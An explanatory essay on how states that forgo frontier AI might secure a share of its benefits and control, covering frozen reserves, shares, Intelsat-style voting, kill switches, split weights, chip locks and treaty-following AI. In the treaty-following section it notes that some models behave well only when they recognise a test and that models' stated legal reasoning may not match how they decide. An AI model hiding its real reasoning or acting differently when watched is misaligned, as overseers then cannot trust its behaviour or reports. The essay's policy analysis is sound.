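Central banks hold reserves, mostly foreign currency and bonds, to pay for imports and support their own currencies. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about €300 billion of Russian assets. More than €180 billion of this was at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments, according to The Brussels Times' *Interest earnings on frozen Russian assets decreased last year*. Russia could still use the gold in its own vaults.

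The Russian assets at Euroclear remain frozen, and Russia still owns them. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) put sanctioned Russian assets at €202 billion, out of a balance sheet of €241 billion. Euroclear reinvests the money, and most of the proceeds go to the European Union to support Ukraine. These payments came to €6.6 billion between February 2024 and early 2026, according to Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark*.

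Until December 2025 the freeze rested on sanctions that all EU governments had to renew every six months, so any one of them could have ended it. The other governments feared that Hungary would, and they adopted a regulation under an emergency article of the EU's treaties that requires only a majority. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the reserves will now stay frozen even if the sanctions lapse. The regulation therefore tied up Russia's money indefinitely and also stopped Hungary from using its veto to end the freeze.

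Belgium had more success. Many governments wanted to use the Russian assets to finance Ukraine, but Belgium feared the financial consequences and doubted that the others would share the risk. The members shelved the idea and agreed on a €90 billion loan instead, as The Brussels Times' *EU: No visible appetite to reopen Russian assets issue* (2026) recounts. Belgium did not prevail alone, since several other governments also had reservations, but most of the money was in Belgium, which probably helped it more than its vote did.

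The frozen Russian assets are still in dispute. In August 2026 Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked to reopen talks on using them, according to Meduza's *Four EU countries push Brussels to reopen the frozen Russian assets debate* (2026). Officials in Brussels replied in September that the assets were not their focus for now. Russia's central bank is challenging the regulation that freezes the assets in the EU's courts, a case described in Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). In November Euroclear's chief executive warned that handing over about €185 billion could bankrupt the company, according to Moskva 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026).

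None of the governments that froze these reserves could impose its will on Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads. Reserves held abroad can therefore become useless long before any state is dominant. But Russia had started a war, and a forgoing state that kept its side of a bargain would give other governments far less reason to freeze its reserves. The case is therefore poor evidence of how likely a freeze would be, though it is good evidence that one is possible.

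It also suggests that property rights give some protection. Nearly five years into the war, European governments have not confiscated the reserves themselves, partly because they worry about the consequences for their own financial system. A dominant state would have less reason to worry about scaring off foreign investors. Weak owners may already get less protection. After the Taliban took power in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York, and it later moved half of the money into a Swiss-based fund that the Taliban don't control.

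### What a fixed sum can still buy

Money can also lose importance even if no one takes any of it. In the earlier example based on Davidson's growth equation, the leader's output rises from 60 units to 15,000 in about 33 years. A payment of 1 unit falls from 1.7% of the leader's economy to 0.007%.

How much this matters depends on what the state wants to buy. The sum would still pay for a hospital, and perhaps a better one if robots made construction cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They think this could make nearly everyone rich by today's standards, but warn that a few people or countries might keep most of the gains.

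Security is different because its price depends on what others spend. A defence budget that deters a neighbour today would not deter that neighbour if its economy had grown 250-fold. Land and minerals would probably also become more expensive as richer buyers bid for them. A fixed sum is therefore much better at meeting a population's material needs than at keeping a country independent.

Roads, schools and power plants that a state builds before the shift are its safest purchases. A dominant state could bomb them or occupy the country, but would usually gain little by it. A power plant might become more valuable because AI needs so much electricity. Nobody can confiscate an education, but it may raise a person's earnings less if AI does most skilled work. Equipment that runs on the leader's software is less secure, since the supplier may be able to switch it off from abroad.

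A country also can't turn a huge payment into infrastructure quickly. It has only so many engineers and building firms, and hurried projects waste money. If a state received half a year's national income at once, much of it would sit in foreign bonds and bank accounts for years before it could be spent on projects such as railways. Until then, it could be frozen as Russia's reserves were. A state that wants payment in advance might do better to ask for some of it as finished power stations, ports and hospitals.

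### Shares in the leader's companies

A shareholder owns a percentage of whatever a company becomes, so shares avoid the main weakness of a fixed sum. In 2025, Bostrom proposed a model for governing AI built around share ownership. In this model, which *open global investment comparisons and critique* summarises, one or more companies develop AGI and accept investment from all over the world, including from foreign governments. The government of their home country, most likely the United States, supports them and enforces safety rules.

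Bostrom argues mainly that courts and investors have tested property rights for a long time, while a new AI institution would have no record. Wide ownership should also make seizure harder, because many influential people, at home and abroad, would lose money. He compares wide ownership with a project owned by the US government, which would shut out about 96% of the world's population.

A stake in a company could gain far more value than cash. A 1% stake in a company worth $5 trillion is worth $50 billion. If the company became a hundred times more valuable, the stake would be worth $5 trillion, while $50 billion in cash would have earned only interest. But any one company's profits may not grow with the economy. Competition may pass most of the benefit on to customers, and the company may issue new shares that shrink existing owners' percentage. A state can reduce the risk of backing the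 wrong company by owning part of each.

Shares may come with votes, though perhaps not many. In one version of the proposal, ordinary shares carry one vote each, two restricted classes carry 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and all three classes earn profits. If a company had 900 ordinary shares, 90 shares with 10 votes each and 10 shares with 1,000 votes each, a foreign government with 100 ordinary shares would own 10% of the company but cast less than 1% of the votes.

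In the model, foreigners can also buy shares, which differs from receiving them as compensation. A poor country could afford few, so a leader that wanted to reward it would have to give it some. A country that bought new shares sold to raise capital would be financing the development it might fear. Buying existing shares from other investors would mostly avoid that problem.

A foreign owner's rights still depend on the law of the company's home country, and the owner can enforce them only in courts whose rulings the government obeys. When the United States was at war with Germany in the First World War, it seized the American business of Bayer, a German chemical company at the technological frontier of its day. The government auctioned the business in 1918, including Bayer's American patents and the aspirin trademark.

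Bostrom accepts that AI companies could be tempting targets for nationalisation, because they might make enormous profits, matter greatly to national security and employ few people who would object. He suggests laws and treaties against seizure, repeated official pledges, and placing some data centres and intellectual property in other countries. Pledges have the same commitment problem as a seat. Putting assets abroad is more promising, because it gives another government something it can physically hold.

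American courts can still restrain a president, as they did over tariffs. But Congress could change the law, and foreign shareholders have no vote in American elections. American pension funds and savers who own the same shares would resist a tax on every shareholder, which would give foreign shareholders some protection. They would have little reason, though, to resist a tax only on foreigners.

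Bostrom doesn't think the chance to invest is currently enough to make America's rivals give up their own AI projects. For a country that was never likely to build frontier AI, a gift of shares could be a good deal. But it would be a gamble, though one with a very high prize, and the country should not rely on the shares for anything essential.

### What can a seat do before the shift?

So far the comparison has counted only the benefit a seat yields each year until dominance arrives. A seat may be worth more than that, because its holder can use it early to affect decisions that last. MacAskill and Moorhouse give international norms as an example. Governments are now setting rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules could influence how many drones they build later. The main treaty on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years with almost no changes.

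The values that developers give AI models could persist in a similar way. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that early work on a model's written specification could set standards that carry over to superintelligent advisers. They ask what a model should do if a president orders something that may conflict with the US Constitution. A forgoing state would want to know how a model responds when one government asks it to help coerce another. A seat that gave the state a say on such questions might still do some good years after the leading state stopped attending meetings.

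In the worked example, if rules adopted early raise the seat's value under dominance from 1 to 3, the chance of dominance above which money is the better choice rises from 44% to 57%.

Votes might also make dominance less likely, for example by capping training computation to slow the leader. At a 50% chance of dominance, the seat is worth 5.5, less than the money's 6. If using the seat lowered that chance to 40%, it would be worth 6.4, even before counting the harm dominance would do.

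But most of these benefits would reach every country, including those that had chosen cash. A state might reasonably take the money and hope that others took the seats. If every state did this, nobody would be there to vote for the cap. Groups of forgoing states would therefore benefit from negotiating together, so that some of them hold seats on behalf of the rest and still get a share of the money.

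A seat also lets a country raise unforeseen harms when they appear, whereas a lump sum is fixed on the day it is paid. Negotiators can estimate the profits a country loses by not building AI, but not the harm from a weapon that nobody has invented. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that unimagined technologies might be most of what an intelligence explosion produces. But a member can't raise a problem that the body's mandate excludes, and the mandates of the UN's AI bodies exclude military uses.

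A voice in international institutions loses value as technology advances faster. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does today, the ten months between the first two sessions of the UN's Global Dialogue would bring more than eight years of change at the current rate. Delegates who met once a year would mostly be discussing decisions that developers had already made.

Early rules can also be easy to undo. A developer can retrain a model, and the industrial states got the 1982 seabed rules rewritten. Decisions are most likely to last if the leader has no strong reason to reverse them or could only reverse them slowly. A forgoing state with limited influence should probably use it on those decisions. Whether a developer could train AI to respect other countries' sovereignty in a lasting way is a separate question.

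### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some deals to share power are possible only while no one knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it got there first. Both might sign, because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

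The argument relies on diminishing returns, meaning that the first fifth of the world's resources does a country more good than the last fifth. If a country's satisfaction equals the square root of its share, for example, a guaranteed 20% gives it a satisfaction of 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything gives it 0.2 on average. By the same rule, a country with an even chance of winning would accept any guaranteed share above 25%. One with an 80% chance would insist on at least 64%, and one with a 99% chance on at least 98%. The range of acceptable deals therefore narrows as the likely winner becomes clearer.

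A realist would question the use of the square root. If governments mainly want power over one another, a 20% share may be worth little to a state whose rival has the other 80%, and a likely winner may prefer to gamble. States as Mearsheimer describes them would probably behave this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply, in effect, that AI could make the total so large that fighting over shares would be foolish, an argument that is more convincing for wealth than for security.

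Both sides would sign because they don't know who will win, but the winner would need another reason to keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume the agreement is binding, and concede that it is very hard to make such commitments credible.

Most forgoing states are not in the position the argument describes. Brazil and Kenya already know they won't win the race, so they have no chance of victory to trade for a guaranteed share. They would gain from a deal between Washington and Beijing only if the two wrote other countries into it. Washington and Beijing might do so if they needed those countries' chips, minerals, electricity or consent. That need is likely to be greatest while both are still unsure of winning and looking for partners. A country that waits until one of them is clearly ahead will have only one buyer for whatever it can offer.

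## Can a seat be backed by something the leader cannot take back?

A country that bargains while it still has something to offer could ask for a vote backed by a switch, key or licence that the leader needs to keep its AI running. If the leader ignored the vote, its AI would stop. The most detailed proposal of this kind takes its voting rules from Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, and adds controls over the hardware.

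### How Intelsat shared control

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States could have built a global system alone. An American company, COMSAT, had ordered the first satellite before the agreement, and European governments dropped the idea of threatening a rival system because their technology was too far behind. Washington wanted partners mainly because a shared system would win it more friends in the Cold War. It also needed other countries to provide ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

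Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long domestic calls, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii, which helped give the US 60.1% of the votes. A limit on new members' votes kept the US share from falling below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without US support.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, however, the US needed another 12.5% of the votes, which it couldn't get without some Europeans. For certain matters, such as budgets or launches, this fell to 8.5% if the members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that much. Europe could therefore delay decisions on these matters but not block them forever, while the US always had to persuade somebody. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

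New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, however much the US used the system, and moved management of the system from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. Those systems and fibre-optic cables later competed with Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

American influence fell because the US had promised in 1964 to renegotiate. Everyone expected the US technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted poor terms at first in return for a later negotiation, when they would be stronger. The US cared more about reaching a quick agreement and controlling early choices, especially the type of satellite, than about what came afterwards.

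Institutionalists can reasonably cite this case as support. The US shared control when it didn't have to, kept its promise to renegotiate, and ended up without a majority in an organisation it had led. This is almost exactly the bargain Ikenberry describes. But the American lead shrank, as expected, so members' votes shifted with the distribution of power, which realists would also predict. The US armed forces also kept their own classified satellites outside Intelsat. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that the US may be less willing to make this trade over AI if its dominance is growing.

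### Fifty-two per cent

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note by MacAskill, adapts the model. He expects its specifics to be wrong. Nine countries would found a joint project to build AGI: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

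Votes would be proportional to ownership. The US would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that stop training frontier models, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the limits on its written specification, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

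With nine founders, two-thirds means six, so any four could block a major decision. This second test matters a great deal, but the draft treaty at the end of the note omits it. The test based on votes alone is weaker than it looks, because companies could own shares without voting. If 22 of the 100 shares belonged to non-voting owners, the US would have 52 of the remaining 78 votes, which is two-thirds. Countries in good standing may hold 10 of those 22 shares, since influence over decisions is listed only as a benefit of full membership.

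Those countries are the forgoing states in this plan. They would get a share of the profits, restricted access to models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would have to buy in to get a vote. MacAskill admits that limiting the founders to a small group is unjust to most of the world, but he thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything.

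The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, makes even less effort to spread votes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An Executive Council of only the United States and China would govern the agreement at first, because MIRI thinks decision-making power should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities". The two could later admit other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI. MIRI wants few members so that the council can change the agreement quickly.

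A state that forgoes large-scale AI training might still be safer under MIRI's plan than under MacAskill's. It would have almost no voice, but both leading AI states would have stopped large-scale training too. In Powell's terms, that slows the growth of the leader's power, which a vote alone doesn't do. The danger is that Washington and Beijing could agree to raise the limits without any other state having a vote.

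### Who could switch off the leader's computers?

Finke considers an agreement more favourable if its signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Several designs for such a system exist, and they protect against different things.

In MacAskill's project, half of the data centres would be in the US, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The switches protect the other countries if the US takes over the data centres after they have produced AGI. He doesn't say whether one government could use the switches alone. If it could, New Zealand might halt the whole project by mistake or under pressure. If several governments had to agree, the US would only have to win over enough of them to prevent a shutdown.

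The obvious way for a government to defeat the switches is to reach them before anyone can use them. A government that decides to seize a data centre on its own soil controls the building, the cables and the police outside.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the US could avoid this by keeping many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and using them remotely. If the US broke its promises, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A dominant US might try to take them back by force, but the host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack on anyone. The US would then have to strike its victim and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking either alone.

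Neither arrangement can stop the leader from copying the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The leader could run the copy on chips outside the agreement. A shutdown would still hurt if it covered most of the leader's computing power, because the leader could run far fewer copies and would struggle to train a successor. A shutdown that covered only a third would inconvenience the leader more than restrain it.

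MacAskill wants the project to deal with copying by encrypting the model weights and giving each founder a part. Six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, so a government that seized the data centre couldn't use them on its own. The same rule would let six allies decrypt the model without the United States, so Washington would probably insist on a veto.

MacAskill includes split weights only "if technically feasible". The basic difficulty is that a chip needs the weights in usable form to answer a question. Once the founders have agreed to decrypt a model for everyday use, whoever controls the building may find a way to copy it. If they do, the other founders' parts of the key no longer protect that model, though they could still protect the next one. Splitting the weights also doesn't take away what the engineers know, so a leader that kept its engineers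 and enough chips could train a replacement.

### Chips that need permission

The chips themselves might enforce the agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that carry a second processor in a tamper-proof casing. This processor checks what the chip is doing against a set of rules, such as a ban on training models above a certain size unless they pass safety tests. It accepts new rules only if every government whose approval is required has signed them cryptographically.

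Each set of rules would expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and the chip would lock unless it received an update. A veto would therefore stop the leader's computers, whereas in most bodies a leader that can't get agreement just carries on. To keep one government from using this threat against all the others, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules for another period.

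In a simpler version, each bloc of states would issue operating licences for the other blocs' chips. Nobody would expect to withdraw them often, but the threat of withdrawal would give states that had fallen behind some leverage to negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology.

Of these devices, only this one could still work after the leader had copied the model. The copy needs chips, and if nearly all powerful chips carried the mechanism, the leader would have few unrestricted chips to run it on. To escape the mechanism, the leader would have to manufacture unrestricted chips, which takes time and is hard to hide. No country today has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Once a country had one, the protection would last only until it produced the new chips.

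Secret tampering is a more immediate danger. If one state found a way to break the locks on its own chips, it could refuse to sign new rules for everyone else and might become the only state free to build what it liked. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to major states.

Inspections help more against large-scale cheating than against theft. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one finished device in a thousand, which would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. But stealing a model may take only one compromised device, and the chance of catching that one is 0.1%. The chips also don't exist yet in a form that rival governments would trust. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop. In the meantime, companies keep installing ordinary chips.

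A small forgoing state is unlikely to get its own signature. Aarne and Petrie considered weighted voting on the rules, but they expect major states to demand a veto, because a hostile majority could otherwise write rules that crippled one country's chips. Smaller states might act together as a single approver. A country in a bloc of forty would then have to persuade the bloc before it could stop anything.

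Withholding chipmaking supplies is the only backing that needs no new technology and no permission from the leader. It slows the leader's expansion but doesn't stop models already running, and it works only until the leader can make its own equipment. Until then, a supplier could insist that every new chip carry the approval mechanism. The restriction would then outlast the supplier's monopoly for as long as those chips made up most of the leader's computing power.

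### Davidson's plan for middle powers

In a post for Forethought, Davidson sets out a plan for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU countries. He doesn't think they should try to build frontier AI themselves, so they would be forgoing states in practice, even without a treaty.

In the first stage they keep as much leverage as they can while AI improves rapidly. The US needs their help to stay ahead of China, and they should demand continued access to the best American models in return. They could host data centres for American AI companies, buy stakes in them, and use their models so widely that cutting off access would be expensive for the companies. If Washington refused access, they should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they could demand switches that would let them destroy the machines in American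 data centres if the US broke the deal.

Davidson thinks this might be enough. Most of the factories, skills and customer relationships that turn AI into income are outside the US. If AI companies compete on price, much of the profit could go to the people who have them.

The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of the first stage. It has to be credible to work, but a country under American military protection would put that protection at risk just by preparing to carry out the threat. China might also turn out to be no better as a patron.

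The second stage applies if the first fails and one country is heading for total dominance. Middle powers would ask for a pause, and for superintelligence that refuses to help anyone attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The US could still grow as rich as it liked. Davidson's optimistic case is that the US doesn't want to conquer Britain or Japan anyway, so it would give up very little and gain their cooperation.

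Davidson also gives the best objection to his own plan. For the promise to bind, the US would have to be unable to break it however hard it tried, whether by retraining the AI, turning it off, building a stronger one, changing the law or bombing the data centres. In effect, the US would have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, which he expects many Americans to find insane.

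Verification would be just as hard. Inspectors might be able to check how a company trained a model, but to know that the promise would hold, they would have to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the model. Davidson compares this to predicting "who would win this civil war". He expects that governments would hand control to such systems gradually, with no clear point at which humans could no longer take it back.

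*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies the same dilemma in commitments that states or companies make through AI agents. These commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, but a false alarm can be disastrous if nobody can intervene. Ruling out intervention would therefore reassure a forgoing state but also make the system dangerous.

### Could AI be made to obey a treaty?

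*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes a less drastic approach, in which a state's AI agents would carry out its instructions but refuse any action that violated a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the treaty provisions that might apply, interpret them, estimate how likely the action was to breach them, and refuse if the risk was above an agreed level. If the text was unclear, the agent could consult the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty.

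Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following AI agents could address the commitment problem by turning promises to share the benefits of AI into "nearly irrevocable commitments". If these agents ran a government's payments, for example, they would keep sending the agreed share even after ministers changed their minds.

Current models are fairly good at international law. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading student competition, and the judges gave them average to superior scores, with a few close to perfect. But the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe the method for identifying customary international law but used a different one to reach their answers. An agent's written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to why it decided an action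 was legal.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an AI system can reflect on legal questions and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge much of this. Some models behave well only when they recognise a test, and one government can't easily check which model another has deployed. Work continues on the broader idea of AI that follows the law, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

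Even if its agents were perfectly obedient, the government could easily get around the treaty. It could give the job to another department's agents if the treaty covered only the foreign ministry's, or train a new agent if the treaty covered all its existing ones.

Patell and Guest call this last problem "succession". One possible answer is an AI system that refuses to help build any successor that lacks the same restriction. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve, and risky, because people may need to change an AI system's goals to correct a dangerous mistake. The same technique could also lock in bad principles permanently. A leader might also get around the restriction by using the AI for ordinary research and then turning the results into weapons without its help.

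A modest version could still be useful. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their models' specifications, and the government could publish any changes. Someone who wanted to use AI against another country would then have to order a retraining or find an unrestricted model, and more people would know about it. Patell and Guest expect these obstacles to make such use only slightly harder, but the measures would require little of the leader and could start now.

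### Organising before the shift

Except for withholding supplies, all the arrangements so far need the leader's consent. Middle powers could instead form a coalition first and use what they already control to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

One design for such a coalition would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would probably meet both thresholds. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country carried out dangerous research, the members would jointly impose penalties agreed in advance, rising from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, they would treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

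A vote in this body would be worth more than one in most of the bodies discussed so far, because the members could carry out the decision themselves. If they voted to stop selling lenses or memory chips, their own customs officers would enforce the ban, and the leader would not get the goods even if it ignored the vote. The European Union had the same advantage in the steel dispute.

A leader can usually break up a coalition by offering one member a private deal or by punishing the first to act. Agreeing the penalties in advance makes this harder. If every member has to respond at the same moment, the leader has to punish them all, including those it depends on. But governments can break their promise to impose the penalties too. A country that sells a third of its exports to the United States would have a strong reason to decide that the research didn't meet the threshold for penalties.

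The claim to self-defence is much less convincing, so the coalition's serious measures are the economic ones. Most international lawyers would probably not accept that training a model is an armed attack, and few middle powers could attack a nuclear state without risking their own destruction.

They also depend heavily on timing. The design assumes that each superpower could eventually gain by joining, since the other would then face economic isolation alone. That works while both still need foreign markets and suppliers. Once a government believes superintelligence is close and will bring total victory, it may accept almost any temporary loss, including complete isolation.

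A smaller coalition could aim for a share in control. MacAskill suggests that the other founders of his project agree among themselves before they negotiate with the US. The Europeans did this over Intelsat, and it also suited the US, because one negotiation was faster than a dozen. They would have more to bargain with over AI, because the US needs European technology to make chips but didn't need it to launch satellites.

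### Why would a leader agree?

MacAskill thinks a leader could gain a lot from sharing control. Partners would help pay for training runs that he thinks could cost a trillion dollars each by the end of the decade. They would also guarantee chip supplies and refuse to sell to rivals. Foreign researchers, and some American ones, might be more willing to work for a project that no single government controlled. The partners could also threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets or build a competing project.

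MacAskill distinguishes two situations. If American leaders expect AI to be about as important as electricity, they will care about sharing the cost but see little reason to accept switches controlled by other countries. If they expect superintelligence soon, they would pay far more for secure supplies and take other countries' threats more seriously. He thinks the first situation is more likely, but that a joint project is more likely in the second. His argument doesn't account for the fact that leaders who expect superintelligence soon would also see more value in controlling it alone.

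A leading state might also restrain itself out of fear of attack. Patell and Guest argue that an American promise of restraint could keep a rival such as China or Russia from starting a preventive war. They point out that during the Cold War the US sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for a better chance of winning. The risk of a preventive war gives Washington a reason to reassure countries that could do it serious harm. Countries without that power, such as Kenya or Chile, would benefit only if the same restraints happened to cover everyone.

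Patell and Guest argue that spending money to show good intentions would reassure nobody, because a leader that secretly planned to dominate others would have even more reason to pay. The payment would keep it safe until it was ready. A penalty that falls only when the leader breaks its word works better, but the penalty has to be larger than everything the leader could gain by breaking it. They conclude that reassurance is hard if everyone is sure that the US will become dominant and wants to use its power. Reassurance is much easier while both the US's dominance and its intentions are uncertain, because a rival then only has to believe that waiting is less dangerous than war.

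Shared danger could also hold an agreement together. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that have agreed to limit AI. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each of them and winning the race be worth U, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If r is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first bloc to cheat would otherwise win, cheating doesn't pay as long as

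U(1 − r)q < 1.

With the suggested values of 1.5 for U and 10% for r, the agreement holds unless the cheat has at least about a 74% chance of winning. The table reverses the calculation to show the risk of catastrophe that would keep a bloc in the agreement.

| Chance of winning after cheating | Risk needed if winning is worth 1.5 | Risk needed if winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | Any risk at all |
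| 75% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% |

Two evenly matched blocs would keep the agreement even if they thought AI was fairly safe. A bloc almost sure to win would keep it only if it believed a race had at least a one-in-four chance of ending in disaster. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They think the danger would be higher in an uncontrolled race, but it would have to be several times higher to keep a clear leader in the agreement.

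The model doesn't include states that can't race. China could respond to American cheating by restarting its own programme, which helps make the agreement stable. A country that had given up its programme ten years earlier could only object.

Restrictions on the leader's capabilities are therefore worth more to weaker states early on. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a promise to preserve the balance of power, for example by capping everyone's computing power, from a promise only to respect other countries' sovereignty. A leader would much prefer the second, since it could keep pulling ahead. They warn that states which accept the second promise may be too far behind to negotiate over an unforeseen weapon when it appears. MIRI also favors acting early, because once someone has trained a dangerous system, inspectors would have to control every computer that could run it, as well as the few places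 that could train it.

The political difficulty is also greatest at this early stage. The current US government opposed even an advisory UN panel, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept their stronger devices today. They also list milder steps, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, but even these need careful drafting. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems could fall outside that definition because it might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

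Intelsat's founders signed an interim agreement in 1964, two years after the US Congress had authorised the system, and left the hardest questions for later. MacAskill's draft treaty also sets up an interim arrangement, and requires a permanent one within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Waiting helped Intelsat's smaller members because the American lead was shrinking. If the American lead in AI grows instead, the AI project's other founders would renegotiate their rights when the United States needed them least. They would do better to settle the permanent terms before the project trains its first model, and to require their consent for any later change.
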